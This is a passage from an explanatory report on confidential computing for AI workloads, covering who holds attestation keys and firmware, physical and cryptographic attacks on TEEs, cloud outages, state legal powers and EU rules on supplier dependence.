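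A regulator might also want to know whether someone is secretly training a model on a group of GPUs. Attestation identifies the software on a chip but doesn't reveal how heavily the chip is working. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs no trusted hardware. An outsider sends the GPU a fresh puzzle that takes a known amount of computing, then times the reply. A slow reply suggests that the GPU is busy with other work. The researchers present these timings as indications rather than proof.

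### What AI companies had deployed by 2026

Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most AI models still ran without confidential computing. In July, Gekker and colleagues reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring it to production inference on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic were doing the same on AWS. Gekker and colleagues described the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial.

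The leading developers have said more about their intentions. OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, and Anthropic co-wrote the design described above. Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Microsoft's cloud product, Confidential AI Inferencing, runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Customers can check that policy through attestation, but this does not show that Microsoft or OpenAI protects the weights of its most capable models in the same way.

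For a 2026 report, Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities in AI security, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. Two people helped write both this report and RAND's earlier one, which weakens the ranking as independent support for RAND's recommendation. One of the two co-founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, and the 2026 report discloses this interest.

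Jain and colleagues blame slow adoption on added delays of roughly 10% to 20%. That explanation is becoming less convincing, since adapted software on Blackwell GPUs often loses only a few per cent of its performance. Gekker and colleagues point to practical obstacles that faster chips won't remove. Developers have to manage keys across large numbers of servers, fit attestation into frequent software releases and monitor programs they cannot look inside. They also need a way to investigate a suspected theft when their own engineers can't inspect the TEE's memory.

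## Who holds the keys, firmware and checking services

Even an AI company that audits its own code and checks every attestation report depends on keys, programs and buildings that belong to others. A control point is a key, firmware, service or facility whose holder can break, withhold or redirect the protection. Concentration risk arises when many users depend on the same few suppliers, who can fail, refuse service or be coerced.

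### Market share and power

A supplier's power to break the protection depends on whether the verifier accepts its signatures, so market share is a poor guide to it. Suppose a key-release service accepts reports from both Intel and AMD processors, but the AI company runs only Intel servers. Anyone who controls AMD's root key could still forge a report that the service would accept, and obtain the key to the model weights. They would lose this power if the service stopped accepting AMD reports, regardless of AMD's sales.

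The power to withhold follows market share more closely, because customers of a dominant supplier have few alternatives. A small supplier can also have this power over customers who cannot switch quickly. The power to redirect belongs to the cloud provider, which chooses the physical machine for each workload. A provider with 2% of the market has as much of this power over its own customers as one with 30%.

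Few companies compete at any level. In cloud hosting, a 2025 comparison by Eisoldt and colleagues put AWS at 31% of the market, Microsoft Azure at 20% and Google at 12%. In server processors, excluding Arm-based ones, Mercury Research put AMD at about 27% of units and 41% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025, with Intel making nearly all the rest.

Judging by company accounts, NVIDIA is far ahead in AI accelerators. It reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, including networking equipment. AMD's data-centre division reported $4.3 billion for the quarter ending in September, including server processors. Google and Amazon also design accelerators but mostly rent them out, so chip sales understate their share of the market. These figures are at least a year old and give only a rough picture of the market at the end of 2026.

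### The control points of one workload

Suppose the hospital's AI company rents the setup that CENSUS tested, a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 on Google Cloud. The table lists the control points in that setup, from the chip factory to the AI company's own releases.

| Control point | Holder | Alternatives | What a failure would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer root keys | Intel and NVIDIA | AMD for the processor; leaving NVIDIA means adapting the software to another accelerator | Forged reports for machines that do not exist |
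| Signed firmware | Intel and NVIDIA | None on the same chips | Reading protected memory, or false measurements |
| Certificate and revocation services | Intel and NVIDIA | Stored copies, until they expire | Genuine machines that cannot prove themselves; stolen keys that still work |
| Verifier services | Intel and NVIDIA | Checking the reports oneself | Approval of a false report, or rejection of a true one |
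| Guest firmware | Google | AWS's published firmware; renting a whole server | A back door inside the virtual machine |
| Key management | Google, if the company uses its key service | An independent service, or the company's own | Decryption of stored data, or loss of access to it |
| Physical custody | Google | Another host, or the company's own building | Interposer attacks |
| Application signing | The AI company | An outside party that must also approve each release | An approved program that leaks prompts or weights |

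The AI company always controls application signing and can take over key management. It can also check the processor's report itself, using Intel's publicly documented interfaces, as CENSUS did. The other control points are much harder to transfer.

### What the chip makers can do with their keys

Intel fuses two secret keys into each processor during manufacture. CENSUS explains that Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. Intel keeps no copy of the other, the root seal key, which the machine uses to derive its attestation key.

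Intel should not know a machine's attestation key, but it could still forge a report because it has access to the private key that certifies attestation keys for that processor. It could create a new attestation key and certify it, and the chain would be valid up to Intel's root. CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements themselves for this reason. That catches a report with the wrong contents, but a forger who holds such a key can fill in the measurements, nonce and certificate hash that the client expects.

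AWS's machines use cloud-specific keys. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, AMD's key distribution service keeps a seed for these keys for each participating cloud. AMD therefore has the material behind the signatures made with them. Anyone who stole one cloud's seed might be able to impersonate any of that cloud's machines that use this kind of key.

Nothing suggests that Intel or AMD has forged an attestation report. But the cryptography would not prevent either company from doing so, so customers have to rely on the companies' conduct and internal security. CNCF (2025), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, describes this dependence on the processor vendor as a difficulty for businesses that want to manage their TEEs independently. A business can choose a different vendor, but it can't use its own root key with Intel's TDX.

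Chip makers could also reach protected data through firmware. A malicious version of Intel's TDX module, for example, could expose the memory of every virtual machine it protects. To test how much of Intel's code an outsider could verify, CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave, the program that signs attestation reports, from Intel's source code and got the same hash as Intel's own version. In April 2025, it found no official instructions or tools for doing the same with the TDX module. The attestation report includes the module's measurement, but customers had to rely on Intel or the cloud provider for the correct value to compare it with.

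### Who does the checking

A verifier service can confirm that a report is genuine without checking the code it describes. *Move fast, make shit*, an essay by an engineer then working on confidential computing at Google, compares several of these services. According to the essay, Intel's service confirmed that a TDX report was genuine and came from a platform with a particular security status, but did not compare the virtual machine's measurements with anything. Microsoft's service likewise returned the measurements for the customer to compare. A customer who relied on the signed verdict alone would have skipped condition *M*, which identifies the code.

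Shared checking software can also become a common point of failure. Automata provides code that verifies Intel reports on 11 public blockchains, and many other projects build on it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the TEE.fail researchers got a forged report past this code on a test network. The code worked correctly, because the forged report had a valid signature. Any project that relied on this check alone would have accepted the forgery, while projects with their own lists of permitted programs or machines had some further protection.

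Microsoft has added its own root of trust on Azure. The virtual TPM signs its statements with a key that Microsoft certifies, so a customer who relies on them needs Microsoft's certificate as well as AMD's or Intel's. Eisoldt and colleagues verified Microsoft's certificate against a key they found in an Azure FAQ, but the authority behind the certificate was poorly documented, which makes it harder to check than the chip maker's.

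### Firmware that the cloud inserts

Each large cloud supplies the firmware that starts its customers' virtual machines. Microsoft once ran a private trial that let customers bring their own firmware, but *Move fast, make shit* reports that too few wanted to maintain it. Firmware has to work closely with the cloud's hypervisor, and customers can't easily debug it without seeing how the hypervisor works. The essay estimates that a proper system for customers' own firmware would cost a cloud at least $20 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain. It suggests that a company such as Red Hat, which has long maintained open-source firmware, could sell a version that customers trust.

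These are one engineer's estimates, but they fit the commercial facts, since cloud customers pay to avoid maintenance and few would take on this job. Publishing the source code is cheaper but still leaves work to do. AWS publishes its firmware, but the essay calls it poorly maintained because it is based on a 2022 release of the open-source original.

On Google Cloud, the hypervisor also supplies the ACPI tables, which are hardware descriptions of the kind that could have opened WhatsApp's servers to an attack. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables. TDX firmware can record them in the first runtime register, but a customer who sees an unfamiliar value there has nothing official to compare it with. Google could therefore insert a back door through the tables even if its firmware were open source and harmless.

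### Two chip makers or one

At present the workload depends on both Intel and NVIDIA, and either company's failure can expose the hospital's records.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems change this arrangement, because NVIDIA designs the processor as well as the GPU. A customer would no longer need to trust Intel or AMD, so fewer companies could break the protection. But a flawed firmware process or stolen signing key at NVIDIA might affect both chips. The customer also could not keep the same GPUs and switch to another maker's processor, which could strengthen NVIDIA's power to withhold access.

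Ownership links make some of the remaining suppliers less independent than they look. In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would invest $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake. The next month NVIDIA agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the companies announced that Intel would build processors for NVIDIA's AI systems. In October AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI bought enough of its chips and AMD met other targets. Amazon and Google, which rent out servers for confidential computing, have invested in Anthropic, a developer that uses them.

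None of these deals transfers a signing key. Intel said the government's stake came with no board seat and no special right to information. The links matter more to someone who judges independence by counting suppliers. A customer who uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU has two suppliers with separate keys but a shared commercial interest. What the US government could demand from either company depends on its legal powers, not on owning shares.

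### Why the building matters more now

Until the interposer attacks of 2025, a customer could treat a valid attestation report as reasonable evidence that nobody had tampered with the machine's memory. WireTap extracted a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard checks still gave the platform the best rating, "UpToDate". The weakness these attacks exploit remains for the life of the hardware.

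Keeping the key from an attacker therefore depends on the physical security of the data centre. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An outsider would have to get past the guards, attach a device to a live server and leave unnoticed.

Some blockchain networks had let anyone join with a machine that could produce a valid attestation report. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, which then sent them the secret its members use to derive their encryption keys. The researchers recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary operators. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could take part or began to do so.

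Secret Network's new rules directly favour a large cloud provider. A machine on Azure can join without anyone's approval because Microsoft's certificate shows where it runs, while a machine elsewhere must be on an approved list or be voted in by the network. Apple's move into Google's data centres, with a ledger of every machine, similarly makes security depend partly on the machines being in a known building.

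Whether a customer can confirm the building depends on the host.

| Host and service | Signed statement that the host controls the machine? |
|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Yes, as part of the attestation |
| AWS with SEV-SNP | Yes in effect, because AMD's signing key identifies the cloud |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through the virtual TPM's certificate |
| Google Cloud, ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines | No |
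| Google Confidential Space, for containers | Yes, through Google's verifier |
| OVH and OpenMetal, smaller hosting companies | No |

Without that statement, a report can falsely appear to come from a Google Cloud data centre. Google publishes its firmware in compiled form, so the Ritual engineer could start it on a TDX server in a basement and produce such a report. According to the essay, Google was working on a way to link reports to its own machines, which might be ready by mid-2026.

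OVH can hire guards too, but its reports do not show whose machine produced them. Intel has specified a remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the owner signs an identifier that already appears in each TDX report. This would put a small host on the same footing as Google. When the essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools for it, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. Smaller hosts therefore lose customers partly because they cannot provide this signature, however good their guards are.

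The physical attacks exposed a weakness in the chips, but they have strengthened the position of the largest clouds. Buyers who choose a large cloud for its physical security are trusting the cloud operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The signature algorithms everyone shares

A customer who uses two chip makers and three clouds could still depend on one signature method, because Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation keys all use ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves. AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA, an older method. *Q-Day survival guide* (Savage, 2026), a presentation by a security engineer at Red Hat, lists both among the methods that a large quantum computer could break.

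In ECDSA, the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point

*Q* = *dG*

Here *G* is a fixed point on the curve, and *dG* means adding *d* copies of *G* together using the curve's addition rule. *Q* and *G* are public, and security depends on how hard it is to compute *d* from them. Someone who could do this quickly could compute Intel's private key from its public root certificate and sign reports for machines that don't exist, without an interposer or access to a data centre.

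Breaking the signature method is the clearest case in confidential computing of one failure affecting every maker that uses such signatures, so switching from Intel to AMD would not help. Lists of known machines would not help much either, because the attacker could also recover the keys of the machines listed. The attacker might also be able to sign false firmware for chips that check firmware with the same kind of signature. The memory encryption uses AES, which doesn't depend on this mathematics, but an attacker with a false report can avoid it.

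Quantum computers are no longer the only concern. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

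Nobody outside the group that knows the details can tell whether ECDSA is affected. The advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests that the affected methods are among the public-key methods those standards replace, which include ECDSA and RSA. But this is an inference, and a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, a move that was previously several years away.

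Chips are harder to replace than software. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

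The chip makers were not close to ready in June 2026, when Savage reviewed their plans.

| Component | State of the post-quantum replacement |
|---|---|
| Intel processors | No published timetable for the root of trust; a keynote speech promised that all products would be ready by 2029 |
| AMD processors | No public timetable |
| NVIDIA GPUs | No public timetable for confidential computing |
| TPM security chips | New specification complete; reference code unfinished, with manufacture to follow |
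| Trustee, an open-source verifier and key-release service | Waiting for new hardware and for standards for its signed messages |

Savage concluded that operators must replace all current confidential computing hardware within two to four years, and warned of shortages and higher prices. That conclusion may be too strong for Intel's quoting enclave, which creates the attestation key in software that Intel can update. Intel might therefore be able to change the attestation signature on existing chips. The check on the earliest firmware is more likely to be fixed in the hardware. Savage also notes that TDX and SEV-SNP protect memory integrity with AES-128, which most cryptographers consider safe, but the NSA's rules require AES-256.

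The delay affects secrecy and signatures differently. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so hospitals already have reason to replace the methods that protect patient records in transit. Attackers can't forge attestation reports until they can break the signatures, but the victims may not know when that happens, since a good forgery looks like any other valid report. Savage considers post-quantum signatures both more urgent than before and further behind.

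Recent results also raise doubts about the main replacement, ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard that relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announces that the latest TPM specification supports ML-DSA for attestation keys. Otto reports that, a few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. Anthropic described no practical break, but was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. These results are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a stronger attack on HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers, though no production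 system was affected.

Chip makers can also sign firmware with LMS or XMSS, which build signatures from hash functions and so do not depend on lattices or elliptic curves. The NSA's rules allow them mainly for firmware, because the signer must track which one-time keys it has already used. That is manageable for a company that signs a few releases a year but much harder for a server that signs a report for every new connection. Attestation will therefore probably depend on lattices for some time. The NSA also tells buyers to look for equipment with enough spare processing power and memory to add other algorithms later.

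## What a dominant supplier or a government can do with that position

A company that holds a control point can stop the hospital's service, refuse to let a program run, or obey a government that orders it to break the protection. The first two have happened with confidential computing hardware or the clouds that host it. The closest public cases of the third involve phones and email.

### Stopping the service

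Whoever runs the host can still shut down a service running in a TEE. ANSSI advises customers to consider this when choosing a provider for any workload, confidential or not.

Most outages are accidents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one that began in its Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Other machines find it through DNS, the internet's address book, and several copies of an automatic program keep its entries up to date. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but another copy installed an even newer list before the slow copy wrote its own. The slow copy overwrote the newer list, and the other copy then deleted the slow copy's list as out of date. This left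 DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but customers could not reliably start new virtual machines for another eleven hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its contact with each one every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. After the repair, it tried to renew so many contacts at once that they expired before it could finish. Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout. The service that issues temporary security credentials had two periods of errors, and some customers could not sign in.

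Confidential computing would not have prevented any of this, because the fault was in AWS's address records. A confidential virtual machine that crashed would have had to wait, like any other, until AWS could launch machines again. The failure of AWS's temporary credentials could have delayed it further if its key-release service relied on them.

Confidential computing can also make it harder to move to a backup. Suppose the hospital's AI company keeps spare capacity on Azure. Azure's firmware produces a different launch measurement, and the evidence comes through Microsoft's virtual TPM. The key-release service won't give the backup its keys unless the company has already approved those values. The company can't fall back on ordinary servers either, because the hospital's client should reject them. So it needs a second site with suitable processors and GPUs and has to rehearse the switch.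 However, a TEE also lets the company consider backup hosts that it wouldn't trust with unencrypted records.

A larger outage hit Microsoft on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect made servers unresponsive when planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams and peak North American demand coincided. According to *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026), the outage lasted nearly 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that hospitals were affected, but organisations that ran Exchange on their own servers were not.

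Physical events can stop a service too. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes drone strikes in March that damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and a cable fault in October that cut main power to a Google data centre in London.

Suppliers sometimes stop service deliberately. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored services within about a week. An American supplier cut off an Indian customer because of European rules, so a customer cannot judge this risk from the supplier's nationality alone.

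Chip makers can stop a service more slowly. In April 2025, after giving long notice, Intel closed the online service that checked attestation reports from its early SGX machines. Owners of newer server processors could switch to a different method. Older processors that didn't support it still worked but could no longer pass remote attestation. Intel's present system also depends on the company, because the signed files that verifiers use to identify current firmware expire after about 30 days. If Intel stopped publishing them, clients that reject expired files would start to refuse genuine machines within about a month.

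Cloud companies earn nothing from outages and employ far more engineers than a hospital does, so a hospital that ran its own servers might well have more downtime. But when hospitals share a cloud, its failures hit them all at the same moment. If ten hospitals each lose their own systems for 20 hours a year on different days, a neighbour can take urgent patients. If all ten use one cloud that fails for 10 hours, each has half the downtime, but no neighbour can help.

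### Refusing to run a program

When Intel introduced SGX in 2015, it controlled which developers could run enclaves in production. Before an enclave could start, the processor required a token from a launch enclave that Intel had written and signed. For a production enclave, the launch enclave issued a token only if the developer's signing key was on Intel's approved list, and getting onto the list required a commercial agreement with Intel. The processor contained a hash of Intel's key, so the machine's owner could not substitute a more permissive launch enclave. Developers could start debug enclaves without approval, but the host could read a debug enclave's memory, so these were useful only for testing.

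Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas of MIT objected in 2016 that this made Intel an intermediary for all enclave software. The best argument for the list was that it might keep out malware, since antivirus programs cannot look inside an enclave. Researchers at Graz University of Technology demonstrated enclave malware in 2019. Intel replied that the attack was outside SGX's threat model and that users should run only code they trust. A later Oxford University study found that enclaves gave malware little lasting advantage, which weakens the case for a central list.

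Intel later relaxed the rule with flexible launch control, which lets the machine's owner choose a different launch enclave by replacing Intel's hash. Linux, which runs on most cloud servers, added built-in support for SGX in 2021, but only on processors that let the operating system set this hash. With TDX and SEV-SNP, customers don't need Intel's or AMD's approval for the software they put in a confidential virtual machine.

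The chip makers still decide which products have the feature. The film industry licensed PC programs to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs only if they used Intel's SGX. When Intel dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation Core processors, people who bought PCs with those chips could not play the discs with licensed software.

### The dispute over trusted computing

The argument over who may use attestation to refuse others began before SGX. In the early 2000s, companies including Intel, Microsoft and HP promoted "trusted computing", which put a security chip called a TPM in each PC so that the PC could report to others what software it was running. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because the chip would keep secrets from the computer's owner.

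Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, worked out the economic consequences using an example in which Microsoft's word processor encrypts documents so that only Microsoft's programs can open them. A law firm that wanted to switch to a rival product would need permission from perhaps a thousand clients to convert the documents they had sent, so it would stay with Microsoft, and Microsoft could raise its prices. Anderson also feared censorship, because a court could order a software company to delete a document from other people's machines. He thought that whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power, and compared this to "making everyone use the same bank".

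Critics proposed a remedy called owner override, which would let a physically present owner make the chip report whatever they chose. For instance, the chip could report that the computer was running Internet Explorer when it was running another browser. Websites could no longer use attestation to shut out rival browsers.

Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused to adopt owner override, which would let owners make their machines send false reports. Defenders of the technology had a strong argument that nobody could then rely on a report from someone else's machine, which is where attestation is most needed. They also pointed out that the chip protects owners against malware, and that it only measures and reports and does not itself stop any program. To address a separate concern about tracking, the designers added ways for a chip to prove it is genuine without revealing which chip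 it is.

This answer does not fully meet Anderson's objection, because attestation is voluntary only while people can manage without the services that require it. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a way for websites to request an attestation of a visitor's browser and device. Rival browser makers and digital rights groups objected that sites could exclude any browser they had not approved, and Google abandoned the proposal that November.

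In cloud computing, the hardware shuts out the cloud provider, which owns the machines. Owner override would let the provider forge an attestation report and read the hospital's records, so the defenders are plainly right in this case. If the AI company's model runs on the hospital's own servers instead, the hospital is the owner shut out, and it cannot inspect the contents of its own machines.

The hospital could end up in much the same position as Anderson's law firm. Suppose it spends two years adapting the model to its own records, and the AI company's key-release service holds the key to the adapted version. If the hospital then wants to run that version in a rival's software, the AI company can block this by refusing to approve the new software's measurement. The hospital can avoid this by holding the key itself, or by securing a contractual right to export its data and the adapted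 model. It has to do so before it signs, because the attestation that protects the AI company's property will also enforce whatever rules they agree on.

### What a state can order

A government that wanted the hospital's records could order the cloud provider to hand over data or keys. It could also order a chip maker to sign altered firmware, or to certify an attestation key for a machine with no TEE. The legal basis for these orders varies widely.

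| Order | Closest law or case | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored data, even from abroad | US CLOUD Act, 2018 | Settled law for the providers it covers |
| Hand over an encryption key | Lavabit, US, 2013 | A court ordered it; the appeal did not settle whether the order was lawful |
| Write and sign weakened software | Apple and the FBI, US, 2016 | A judge ordered it, but the case ended without a final ruling |
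| Keep the ability to remove encryption | UK Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Law for telecommunications operators; its reach to chip makers is untested |
| Certify a false attestation key | None known | Conjecture |

The CLOUD Act requires providers of communication or remote computing services under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Investigators still need the appropriate legal order, which is normally a warrant for the contents of messages or files. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

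The act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt the data it hands over, as the US Department of Justice stated in 2019. If only the hospital holds the key to its stored records, a US order to the cloud provider yields only ciphertext. If the cloud provider also runs the key service, it may be able to produce the records in readable form. Confidential computing therefore gives legal protection if the customer keeps the keys elsewhere. A US AI company can still be ordered to hand over any prompts or logs it can read.

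theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* goes further. It argues that a US-owned provider could have to change its attestation policy, push a firmware update or release keys under a court order or a national security letter, a secret demand that needs no judge. This runs together several powers. The CLOUD Act concerns data that a provider already controls and does not mention firmware, and national security letters can obtain only certain records about customers, not keys or contents. Its author also discloses an interest, as his firm builds AI systems for customers who want to own their infrastructure. But the underlying distinction is sound, because hiding data from a host does not change whose courts the host must obey.

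Courts have considered orders to hand over keys and to weaken software. In 2013 a US court ordered the email provider Lavabit to surrender the private key that protected all its users' connections, although investigators were targeting only one account. The owner eventually handed it over and closed the service. An appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against Lavabit because the company had raised its main objections too late.

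The Apple case comes closest to an order for false firmware. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write and sign a version of the iPhone's software that would let the FBI try unlimited passcodes on a dead attacker's phone. The order rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple contested the order, and a judge in New York refused a similar request while the dispute was under way. The FBI withdrew after someone else unlocked the phone for it. Intel or NVIDIA would probably make the same arguments as Apple, but no higher court has ruled on those arguments.

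British law lets the government serve a secret notice requiring an operator to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025, after press reports of such a notice, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new users in the UK.

An order to a chip maker alone would often achieve little, because a spy with a forged attestation report would still need the cloud provider's help or control of the network. But Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the three largest cloud providers are all American companies, so one government could approach both a chip maker and a cloud provider. It could also take simpler steps, such as demanding logs from the AI company. Under intelligence laws, it might use secret orders to demand more than the public cases show, and outsiders would not know.

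China has raised the same worry about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims that NVIDIA's chips could include tracking and remote shutdown. US lawmakers had recently proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their location. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control, and argued that a kill switch would help hackers.

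The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, so there is no public evidence for rejecting NVIDIA's denial. Attestation cannot confirm the denial, because NVIDIA supplies both the firmware and the reference values used to check it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that uses its GPUs' confidential computing features to estimate which country a chip is in. Customers can decline to install it, but a government could later make such software compulsory.

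*Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) argues that the present technology leaves nobody sovereign, because Europeans have to trust chip makers outside Europe and Americans are exposed to relay attacks that can divert a connection anywhere in the world. Sardar's slides, from an internet standards meeting in July 2026, propose a research group on accountability in confidential computing.

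### How regulators treat the dependence

Financial regulators mainly want banks to survive the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to assess whether they rely too heavily on one technology provider and to plan how they would leave any provider that supports an important function.

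DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors designate critical providers and oversee them directly. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and make recommendations. They can fine a company that obstructs an inspection, but not one that rejects their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of a provider's services.

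Intel, AMD and NVIDIA were not on the list. DORA counts support through firmware updates from a hardware provider as a technology service, so a chip maker might qualify if it supplied that service directly to banks. Most banks use the chips through a cloud, so supervisors see the cloud company first. A bank that uses two clouds could still note in its own assessment that both depend on Intel's signing keys.

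The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England and two financial regulators then supervise the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury had still not designated any suppliers in January 2026, when a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. The committee's chair had already asked after the AWS outage why Amazon had not been designated.

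France's SecNumCloud scheme, which ANSSI runs, also restricts who can control a provider. Section 19.6 of version 3.2 requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits how much of it foreign companies may own. The section also aims to prevent foreign suppliers from obtaining customers' data. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not enough to meet these requirements. A TEE might help keep data from a foreign supplier, but it doesn't change who owns the company that runs the servers.

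American technology can still qualify if a European company controls the service. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified a cloud from S3NS, which runs Google's software in France and is controlled by the French defence group Thales. Google does not operate the cloud, but S3NS still needs Google's updates over the long run.

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set rules of this kind for the whole EU. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for clouds that serve the public sector.

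| Level | Main requirements concerning foreign control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it need not report unexploited flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too; a foreign-controlled provider must guard against foreign access to data, foreign sanctions and interruption of service |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, except for approved countries that, among other conditions, cannot force a provider to disrupt service |
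| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions; no foreign control over the design or maintenance of the software |

Almost every cloud that serves a public body would have to meet level 1. A government's risk assessment could require a higher level for some sectors, including healthcare, so a public hospital in Germany might need a cloud that meets level 2 or 3. Private hospitals could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later make those assessments compulsory for some sectors.

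Confidential computing could be one of the technical measures against foreign access at level 2. It would not satisfy the rules on sanctions and interruption, and it cannot prove that data stay in the EU. At level 3, unless the Commission approved the United States, an American-owned cloud would fail no matter how well it encrypted memory.

The effect of Level 4, the strictest level, on TEEs depends on whether "software components" includes the firmware inside a processor. If it does, no service built on Intel's, AMD's or NVIDIA's confidential computing could qualify, because those companies control the design and updates of that firmware. If it does not, a cloud could qualify while an American company held the root of trust. The proposal's separate purchasing rules favour suppliers that use hardware designed or made in the EU, but its explanatory text suggests capping all such European benefits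 together at 15 points out of 120.

The act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Several European organisations support it, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the Commission treats dependence as a matter of information security, and that the act is more likely to preserve the present market than to help public buyers build up open-source European alternatives.

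Johannes Schätzl, a German Social Democrat whom Stan quotes, said that Europe should measure its digital sovereignty by whether it can keep operating during a failure like the Microsoft outage. A European-owned cloud could fail that test as easily as an American one if its customers had no other provider to switch to.

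## Does confidential computing remove risk or move it?

A hospital that moves its model into a TEE has less to fear from the cloud's administrators and more to fear from a theft of Intel's signing keys. One view is that this only moves the risk. The argument runs as follows:

1. TEEs reduce the trust that a user must place in the host.
2. They add trust in the chip maker and in whoever verifies attestation reports.
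3. Those companies are few.
4. A failure at one of them would expose many users at once.
5. Confidential computing therefore moves risk from many hosts to a few suppliers and concentrates it there.

Singh, Cobbe and colleagues make nearly the whole argument in *Enclaves in the Clouds*, but they worry more about the large cloud companies than about the chip makers.

### Premise 1: less trust in the host

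In *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the European Data Protection Supervisor, Attoresi writes that the technology removes the need to trust the infrastructure's owner or operator. Germany's data protection authorities disagree. Their joint resolution, DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), tells customers to assume that a cloud operator has ways to reach the data. The authorities argue that keeping the operator out is much harder than keeping other tenants out, because the operator has physical access to the machines and can manipulate both hardware and software. They also warn that data may briefly be readable if a system decrypts them while switching from the key for stored data to the key for data in memory.

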